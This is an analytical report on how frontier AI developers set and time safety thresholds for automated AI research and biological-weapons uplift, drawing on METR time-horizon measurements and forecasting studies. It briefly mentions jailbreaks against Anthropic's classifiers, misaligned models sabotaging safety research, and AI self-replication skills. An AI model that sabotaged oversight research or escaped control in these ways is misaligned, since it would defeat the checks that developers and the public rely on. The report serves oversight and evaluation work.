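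Google DeepMind says in both 2025 versions of its framework that it may test more often or change its alert thresholds if the pace of progress suggests that its safety buffer is no longer adequate. Few developers had acknowledged so directly that a buffer can become outdated. But the company does not commit to making these changes, and version 3.0 does not quantify the buffer.

### What Google DeepMind assumed about 2030

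Shah and colleagues published their paper in April 2025, two months after version 2.0. They describe the framework as Google DeepMind's way of putting its plans against misuse into practice, and they set out five assumptions that guided their wider approach to safety. Each has a particular use:

| Assumption | Use |
|---|---|
| The current way of building AI will continue | Choose safety methods that fit today's training process |
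| AI abilities will not stop at the human level | Use AI to help people supervise more capable AI |
| Powerful AI is plausible by 2030 | Favour protections that the company can add quickly at any time |
| AI may accelerate its own development | Hand more safety work to AI as progress speeds up |
| General ability will not jump without a jump in its inputs | Test methods step by step, and plan only for the next few increases in scale |

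Shah and colleagues define powerful AI as a system at least as good as the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of tasks that need no physical work. They use 2030 as a planning constraint, without predicting that such AI will arrive by then or giving a probability. If AI this capable could arrive within five years, a safety method that needs ten years of basic research cannot be the main plan. That reasoning holds even if the AI arrives in 2040. The main downside of planning for too early a date is that slower, more thorough methods get less attention.

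Shah and colleagues support such a wide range of dates by pointing out that forecasts disagree and keep changing. One detailed forecast from 2020 had a median date of 2052 for AI as transformative as the industrial revolution, and its author brought that forward to 2040 two years later. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task by 2061, and those surveyed in 2023 put the date at 2047. Shah and colleagues also point out that experts have a poor record. In a review of 95 predictions made before 2015, expert forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

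They consider it plausible that training compute will keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, and that better algorithms will keep doubling effective compute every eight months. Together, these give 11.3-fold growth in effective compute a year, close to Anthropic's estimate of 11.8-fold before it adds its guess about improvements made after training. In early 2025, then, the two companies made similar assumptions about the normal pace of progress.

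The fifth assumption, approximate continuity, matters most for testing. Shah and colleagues expect general abilities to rise fairly smoothly as developers add compute, data and research effort. They can tolerate sudden improvements only if these are not too large or too frequent and are confined to narrow skills, and they note that less predictable progress requires wider safety margins. But they don't assume that progress will be smooth over time. If AI takes over AI research, research effort could increase so sharply that ability leaps within a few months, while still rising smoothly relative to that effort.

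Only some of the rules in the early frameworks adjust if AI research accelerates. A rule that calls for a new test after a fourfold rise in effective compute still works, because the tests happen sooner. A six-month interval or a yearly review does not get shorter, and neither does the time it takes to build safeguards, unless the people building them speed up too.

Shah and colleagues expect AI to supply that extra speed. A sudden leap would then look much more like ordinary progress when measured against the total thinking that goes into safety, including thinking by AI. AI could speed up writing code, analysing test results and searching for flaws. It would help less with hiring security staff, arranging outside audits or running laboratory studies with volunteers, which better software would barely shorten. The approach also depends on trusting the AI that does the work. Shah and colleagues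 concede that a misaligned model could sabotage safety research, and that people might struggle to check novel research.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. It noted that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before, which let it release better models more often. That weakened the case for its 2023 promise to test at every doubling of effective compute. OpenAI now ties its tests to events such as the release of a frontier model or the internal use of a much more capable agent, and relies on automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases.

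For self-improvement, a model reaches the High level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. The only safeguard the framework requires at this level is stronger security. OpenAI explains the level mainly as a way to gain time to prepare for the Critical level. The safety research, operations and security needed at Critical are large investments, so OpenAI says it should have made significant progress on them by the time a model reaches High. The time between the two levels is therefore OpenAI's safety buffer, but the company does not estimate how long it will last.

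In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz questioned the choice of 2024 as the baseline for self-improvement, arguing that with a 2021 baseline OpenAI would already have been very close to High when it published the framework. The framework uses 2021 as its baseline for biology. The later baseline for self-improvement excludes any speed-up researchers had already gained by 2024.

A model reaches the Critical level, which is for full automation of AI research, by meeting either of two indicators. The "leading indicator" is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The "lagging indicator" is an improvement of one model generation, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, with the faster pace continuing "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024. If a model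 reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The tests for acceleration differ as follows.

| Framework | Baseline | Speed-up | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Early 2018 to early 2024 | 2× | One year, observed or projected |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | 2020 to 2024 | Substantial, for example 2× | Not stated |
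| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "Historical rates" | Substantial | Not stated |
| OpenAI, version 2 (lagging indicator) | 2024 | 5× | "Several months" |

### Does OpenAI's test report too late?

Mowshowitz objected that a developer using the lagging indicator would recognise far too late that it had reached the critical speed. At four weeks per generation, OpenAI could go through about three generations before recognising this, and probably at least four, because each new model would help to build the next.

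A LessWrong post from May 2026, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, extends the argument. It takes "several months" to mean six and makes the generous assumption that research jumps immediately to five times its normal speed and stays there. Progress during the wait is then the speed multiplied by the time.

| Wait at 5× speed | Progress, in months at the 2024 rate | Generations, at four weeks each |
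|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 | 3.3 |
| 6 months | 30 | 6.5 |
| 7 months | 35 | 7.6 |

The post equates the six-month case with roughly three years of progress, which is slightly too high. A fivefold speedup would produce 30 months of progress in six months, and nearly three years in seven. Either amount is much larger than the margins developers had used before. At Anthropic's baseline of 35-fold annual growth, 15 months of progress is an 85-fold increase in effective compute, and 30 months is about a 7,200-fold increase.

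If research keeps accelerating, much more progress happens during the delay. Suppose the speed of research doubles every three months. It then reaches five times normal speed in seven months, and about 17 months' worth of normal progress happens before the clock starts. The next three months add almost 22 months' worth, instead of the 15 they would add at a steady five times normal speed, and six months add 65 instead of 30.

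The author adds that Anthropic used a twofold threshold instead of a fivefold one. But if Anthropic waits to observe the acceleration, its threshold allows more progress than OpenAI's, because a full year at double speed is 24 months of progress, while a three-month wait at five times the speed is 15. Anthropic's advantage is that its threshold includes "projected" acceleration, so it could act after a month or two if it expected the pace to hold for a year. OpenAI's threshold is a lagging indicator and has no such provision.

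Waiting before declaring an emergency helps avoid false alarms. Two models might come out four weeks apart because one was late, so a company that halted all development after a single quick release would sometimes do so needlessly. But a test that takes months to rule out false alarms works better as a final check than as a warning. OpenAI may agree, since Mowshowitz was told that the lagging indicator is a secondary backstop.

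OpenAI's defence therefore depends on acting earlier on other grounds, and its framework provides some. OpenAI requires extra safeguards during development for any model it forecasts will reach Critical, and it promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. The leading indicator could also trigger a halt before research had run at five times normal speed for months. These provisions answer much of the objection about timing if OpenAI makes the forecasts and believes them.

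The leading indicator is a weak point, however. The LessWrong post argues that it also comes too late, because it requires a model that already does research better than the best people. OpenAI names no test for it. The 2023 framework had a much lower threshold that was easier to check. Mowshowitz notes that a model could then reach Critical by conducting AI research fully autonomously, for instance by finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency of compute.

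The lagging indicator is also hard to measure. OpenAI does not define a generation of improvement or say how to decide whether two improvements are equal. The post cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, of how fast algorithms for the first stage of training improve. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, roughly a threefold range, even though the author calls this the best-measured trend. The author suspects that measurement error of this kind could already hide a fivefold acceleration. That seems overstated for a trend that researchers can follow for years, because fivefold is well outside the range. The worry is more reasonable when OpenAI would have only a few months of data, much of it about gains made in later stages of training, which are harder to measure.

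The post makes two more complaints about who decides. By the author's count, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluation in the safety report for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI can also lower its required safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. An acceleration would make those conditions harder to keep, because a developer that pauses for one month when everyone is moving at five times the old speed falls behind by what used to be five months of progress.

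The post proposes replacing the speed test with a fixed level of ability. OpenAI would halt when a model's time horizon, as METR measures it at a 50 percent success rate, passed two months, and an independent body would judge whether it had. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading machine learning conference without AI, though the post acknowledges that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. With the time horizon doubling about every 3.5 months, the post estimates that this would leave around two years to prepare. In the comments, a reader argued for stopping immediately, and someone replied that a future red line was politically easier to accept.

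A fixed level has clear advantages over OpenAI's test. It needs no baseline year and no waiting period, and outsiders could see a model approaching it. The two-year estimate is less secure, because it assumes that research keeps its present speed until a model reaches the red line, which is meant to detect research speeding up. If research sped up fivefold before then, the time horizon would double every three weeks. The measurement would also be expensive. Evaluators would need many tasks that take skilled people about two months, and would have to start paying people to complete them long before any model came close to the red line.

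## 2025: the first biological weapons thresholds and the forecasts made about them

Biology was the first area in which developers had to act on a severe-risk threshold, ahead of AI research. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run code, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. Both companies acted because they could no longer confidently rule out that their models could help a novice make a biological weapon, though neither had established that its model could do so.

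### Anthropic's decision to prepare early

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under its older safeguards because the model was far enough below the threshold. But the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and the company expected later models to come near the threshold soon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to give its next top model stronger protection even if tests had not yet shown that the model needed it. It wanted the safeguards ready in advance and expected to have to refine the first version.

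This left three months at most, but some of the work was already done. Anthropic's researchers had developed classifiers, separate AI models that read what users write and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. Before the launch, the company paid outsiders to try to get past these classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This and other testing found a few potentially effective jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and Anthropic developed fixes. Anthropic also put more than 100 security controls in place. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, so stealing such a large file would take a long time.

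Anthropic had in effect replaced the alarm with a forecast, by assuming that its next model would be close to the threshold.

### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4

In the system card for its Claude 4 models, the safety report published with them, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. Any dangerous model should pass a rule-out test, so a model that fails one is probably not dangerous. Passing is much weaker evidence of danger, because a harmless model might pass too. To show that a model has crossed a threshold, a developer needs a rule-in test, which is harder to run and typically involves a trial with human participants. Anthropic relied mainly on rule-out tests.

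Anthropic asked how much further a person with a basic scientific education would get in obtaining and using a weapon with the model than with the tools available in 2023. Where it could, it tested versions of the model without the training that makes Claude refuse harmful requests, since an attacker might find a way around the refusals. It then compared the results with its thresholds and considered all the results together.

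| Test | Result that would count towards ruling out danger | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Uplift of 2.8× or less | 2.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% | 83%, above the 80% rule-in mark |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Below the expert average of 22.1% | Above it, as was Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Beats experts on fewer than 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

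In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model. Graders from Deloitte gave the internet group an average of 25 percent and the group with Claude Opus 4 an average of 63 percent. Uplift, the ratio of the second score to the first, measures how much a model improves what people can do. Anthropic's analysis suggested that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

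Claude Opus 4 was inside the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit. That was reasonable. The internet group's score of 25 percent had a margin of 13 percentage points either way, and a score of 22.5 percent would have put the uplift at exactly 2.8, the limit. Uplift had also risen by a full point since the previous round, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 1.53, and was now only about a quarter of a point below the limit. Better prompting after release might have closed that gap.

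The same trial could hardly have proved that the model was dangerous. The internet group scored 25 percent, so even if everyone using Claude had written a perfect plan, the uplift would have been 4, below the 5 that signalled significant risk. Anthropic offered a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative threshold. If that means a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups, it was also out of reach, because the largest possible gap was 75.

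Some of the evidence was reassuring. Every participant made at least one critical error, and Deloitte's specialists thought the model's mistakes would still have stopped many attackers. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the knowledge questions, though Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. Anthropic was also unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge, and how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift. These doubts made it harder to rule out that the model was dangerous, though they did not prove that it was.

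Claude Sonnet 4, the less capable of the two models Anthropic released that day, had an uplift of 1.70, and Anthropic kept it under the older, weaker safeguards.

When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it was still investigating whether the model needed ASL-3, and said it might return to the weaker safeguards if not. It observed that such decisions take longer as models get closer to a threshold. The case for acting in the meantime depends on unnecessary safeguards doing much less harm than missing ones. The classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked harmless requests. The company could switch them off again, but it could not take back stolen weights or undo an attack. A fairly small chance that the model has crossed the threshold is therefore enough to justify the safeguards. The same chance would be a weaker argument for a long halt in development, which has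 much greater drawbacks.

### OpenAI's argument from small steps

Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT Agent, released on 17 July 2025, was OpenAI's first product in the High category for biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls this classification precautionary and acknowledges that there was no "definitive evidence" that the model could help novices create known threats, though Fortune took the classification to mean that it could.

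OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High and that the new one was a little better. Each recent improvement looked minor by itself, but OpenAI believed that several together could move a model past the threshold. This reasoning fits the framework's fixed 2021 baseline for biology.

The test results were mixed:

- On virology troubleshooting, ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human score of 40 percent.
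- On finding errors in laboratory protocols, it set a new high for OpenAI's models but stayed below the median expert's 42 percent.
- On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly. OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose questions that o3 usually got wrong, which flatters the newer model.

OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it could give the most uplift to graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already have laboratory experience and judgement. A less experienced user could lose months and thousands of dollars to the model's mistakes. The High threshold is defined in terms of novices, so it does not describe the people the experts expected to benefit most.

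When GPT-5 followed in August, OpenAI treated its reasoning model as High too.

### Forecasters expected the virology score after 2030

At about the same time, forecasters learned that they had badly misjudged how soon one of these test results would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with excellent forecasting records, among other things, when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. This is a harder standard than the average expert score that Anthropic used. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, the test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, written with 57 virologists and meant to be hard to answer with a web search.

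*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to reach this standard until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, adds that AI had probably met a second standard, on long questions about creating biological threats. METR (2026) reports that o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

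The median expert among the forecasters had also put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the top team. Taken literally, these estimates mean that o3's score should have raised the estimated risk fivefold.

Later in 2025 the institute asked a different panel of 77 forecasters about the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028, and the median answer was again 0.3 percent. There are several possible reasons the estimate did not rise. The second panel had different members, some of whom may not have known about o3. AI companies had also added safeguards, and the first panel had expected safeguards, combined with compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, to bring the risk most of the way back down. Forecasters may also give a test score less weight after a model achieves it and no visible consequences follow.

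### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The second panel's main job was to predict the outcome of an experiment on whether high scores translate into practical help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The models included Claude Opus 4 and o3, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

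From late June to late August 2025, participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a modified virus commonly used in research. Staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which group had produced each sample.

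Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The AI group did better on smaller measures. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The share of participants who reached a step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the four main tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the data after the fact and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

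The top of that range is just under the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Anthropic scored whole written plans, while 1.42 is an estimate for a single task. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise 2.9-fold. The participants' actual completion rates show no such rise, but too few people finished to rule one out.

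The trial's main weakness is its low statistical power. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 percent. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant about 12 percent of the AI group succeeding instead of 6.6. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take at least 300 people in each group by a standard calculation, roughly four times as many as took part.

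Participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although much laboratory work is visual. But participants who used the models more did not do noticeably better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. The trial was easier than a real attempt because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some steps.

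### What the forecasters got wrong in each direction

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the second panel overestimated how well the novices would perform, and especially how much AI would help them.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When AI matches the top virology team (first panel) | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
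| Novices completing the core tasks with the internet only (second panel) | 12% | 6.6% |
| Novices completing them with AI as well (second panel) | 27% | 5.2% |

Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, predicting 30 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The forecasters with the best general records predicted 8 and 16 percent, respectively. After seeing the results, the panel lowered its median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

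Forecasters expected the test score at least five years too late and its practical effect too early. A framework can make both errors at once. A model would have crossed a threshold based on the virology test score in April 2025, but no model in this trial would have crossed one that required proof that novices do better in a laboratory. Anthropic's 2023 guess about when ASL-3 would become relevant looks accurate if judged by when it switched the safeguards on, but it did so because it could no longer rule the danger out, and the danger itself may have come later.

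Waiting for laboratory proof would create its own timing problem. Hong and colleagues published their study in February 2026, nearly eight months after starting it and longer than Anthropic's six-month interval between full assessments. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 before the participants had finished. A developer that insisted on such evidence would always be judging a model it had already replaced. This is a good reason to act on a rule-out judgement and accept some false alarms.

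The trial measured mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as a worst-case estimate. When Parry and colleagues asked about repeating it with newer models, the panel's median forecast for the AI group was 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. If those forecasts are right, Anthropic and OpenAI acted years before novices would gain much in the laboratory. But the forecasts extrapolate from a single small trial, and if they are off by as much as the forecast for the virology test was, the safeguards may have been early by only a year or two.

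## 2025 to 2026: measured capability trends and what would show drift

Every warning time calculated so far depends on a growth rate, and forecasts of single events, such as the virology score, have been unreliable for estimating that rate. Since March 2025, researchers have instead had a regular series of measurements, which they can also use to look for drift, a growing gap between the pace of progress a framework assumes and the pace people observe. A company that underestimates the pace will have its safeguards ready too late, while one that overestimates it will pay for safeguards and hold back products earlier than it needs to.

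### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely used series comes from METR, whose researchers Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. The time for each task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

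P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete a task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon and β = 1 would succeed on 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. A two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, while someone who already knew the project might need less. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on average across two-hour tasks, but its success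 rate varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR finds the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of the horizon against each leading model's release date and fitting a straight line. For example, METR estimates a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. Between those two models, the horizon doubled 2.4 times in nine months, or once every 3.7 months.

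### From seven months to under four

In March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The later estimates are faster:

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 107 to 161 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | Not given |
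| October 2026 | Since 2023 | 129 days (4.2 months) | 104 to 158 days |
| November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months | Not given |

The January figures are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision that expanded the task set from 170 to 228, and the October figure is from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR added much longer tasks in November. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

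The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar pattern in its own tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. In tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, success rates rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The cyber estimate is now a year old, but it is a reminder that capabilities improve at different rates in different fields.

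A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows 2^(*m*/*d*)-fold in *m* months. The effect on a fixed schedule is large:

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3× | 1.7× | 2.8× |
| 7 months | 1.3× | 1.8× | 3.3× |
| 4 months | 1.7× | 2.8× | 8× |
| 3.6 months | 1.8× | 3.2× | 10× |

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its evaluation interval from three months to six. Time horizons were then growing about 1.8-fold every six months on the long-run trend. At the latest rate, they grow that much in three months, so a company that wanted the same amount of change between tests would have to test every three months, as Anthropic once did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise yearly reviews, and in a year horizons grow threefold on the long-run trend but tenfold at the latest rate.

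Time horizons don't convert directly into effective compute, so they can't show how much sooner Anthropic's fourfold compute trigger would now go off.

### How far to trust the measurements

Any one model's time horizon is uncertain by a factor of about two. METR's 95 percent range for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate rose by 55 percent for GPT-5 and fell by 57 percent for an early GPT-4, which made the measured trend steeper.

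Long tasks are the weakest part of METR's task set. In January, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five of them, relying on estimates for the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert, reviewers also judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that measurement is becoming more difficult. Even in the new set, most of the human times are estimates.

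The estimated growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not affect the growth rate. But the growth rate would also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

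Another difficulty with the slope is METR's assumption that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and, using 228 tasks and 26 models, found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

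This casts some doubt on the very fast growth estimated for models since 2024. GPT-4o, released that year, had a horizon of about six minutes, so part of the measured growth came from crossing the easy stretch. It casts less doubt on the latest figures, because the best models passed that stretch in early 2025 and their horizons have kept doubling at least as fast as METR's estimate for the period since 2023.

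Lewis (2026) objects more generally, in *General capability*, that no measure of AI ability has a true scale. One extra degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but nobody knows whether one extra point on a benchmark, or one more doubling of the horizon, is always the same increase in ability. If Lewis is right, a curve alone cannot prove that AI is accelerating. This is a serious problem for a threshold defined as "twice the normal rate of progress", but much less of one for a threshold defined as a particular task, because a company can test whether its model does the task without knowing how much ability separates two scores.

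### Signs of drift and who could see them

A company or an outside critic could look for at least six signs that progress differs from what a framework assumes. The first four in the table suggest faster progress, and the last two suggest slower progress.

| Sign | Data needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a threshold before its safeguards exist | The date the company could no longer rule the threshold out, and the date the safeguards passed their tests | The developer |
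| Tests become too easy to rule anything out | Results for each task, and human times for harder tasks | METR and other evaluators, and developers for their internal tests |
| Forecasts come true early | Dated forecasts with probabilities, written down in advance | Outside forecasters, and developers for their own forecasts |
| Several releases fall inside one review cycle | Release dates, and the rise in ability between releases | The public, except for models that companies use only internally |
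| Doubling slows down | Horizons of several successive models on tasks timed on people | METR and government institutes |
| High scores have little real-world effect | Records of real work, and trials with a comparison group | Mostly developers, with some trials by outsiders |

Late safeguards are the most direct sign of drift, because a framework exists to prevent them. They are also the hardest for outsiders to spot, because a company may publish the date it switched its safeguards on but not the date its staff first doubted that the model was below the threshold. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are not yet among the most capable, would make much of this visible. A company using it would publish the scores below which it feels confident that a model is safe, and a projected timeline for reaching each level of security. Every three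 to six months, it would also send an outside auditor its estimates of when it will reach the thresholds. Anyone with this information could check whether scores were rising faster than security.

Tests that a model passes too easily are a common but ambiguous sign of drift. Anthropic's checkpoint for automated AI research used software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Thirteen months after adding it to its policy, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon of 5.3 hours falls inside that range. The checkpoint had worked as a warning, but it could no longer provide reassurance about later models. Developers then need a harder test, and long tasks are slow to produce. METR says that even running its existing tests on one model takes at least one or two weeks.

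*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a forecast that Cotra made on 14 January 2026, shortly before joining METR. Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance that it would exceed 40. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66. If the November reports of week-long tasks are right, the outcome is close to the top of Cotra's predicted range with a month left in the year.

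A single result that comes earlier than forecast can be bad luck, and people write about their surprises more often than their successes. Progress has also been slower than some forecasts. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), ryan_greenblatt recalled that there had been fairly good arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Horizons doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024, so progress was faster than before but much slower than the eight-hour forecast required. To detect drift, a company would need to record many forecasts and count how many came true early and how many late. If its forecasts are good, the two counts should be about equal.

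Release dates are the easiest evidence to collect. METR's page lists at least six OpenAI models released between August 2025 and May 2026, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. That period is shorter than the year OpenAI allows between reviews of its framework. This count overstates drift if each release improves capability only slightly. The growth figures above are more informative because drift depends on the total rise in capability between reviews.

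A slowdown would take time to recognise. If the doubling time went from four months back to eight, the best model's horizon after six months would have grown 1.7-fold instead of 2.8-fold, leaving it 40 percent below the old trend. Each horizon estimate is uncertain by about a factor of two, so one new measurement could not confirm the slowdown. After a year the gap would be nearly threefold and much easier to see. Comparisons between models on the same tasks are somewhat more precise, because the estimates share many of the same errors. Even so, one disappointing model would not be enough evidence for a company to lengthen its evaluation interval.

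### Do higher scores mean faster research?

High scores matter most for AI research thresholds if they translate into faster research. METR ran the first careful trial of this in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19 percent longer when allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

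METR repeated the experiment with later tools and more people. In February 2026, it estimated that returning programmers were now 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits were 4 percent faster, though both ranges included no effect. METR did not trust these estimates and decided to change the experiment's design, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the tasks on which AI helped most were the most likely to be missing. Many people had also begun running several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took. Both problems get worse as the tools improve, so this kind of trial becomes less reliable as AI helps more.

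In November, METR ran a pilot that avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes how participants used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 for eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up, which is a large gain between two model generations. But the pilot covered only one task with an easily measured goal, and it counted only the time people were actively working. The pilot also does not show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

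#### The evidence from inside Anthropic

An AI company needs to know whether its research as a whole is speeding up, and only the company has the records to find out. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is based on extensive access to the company's data. Its main public measure is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

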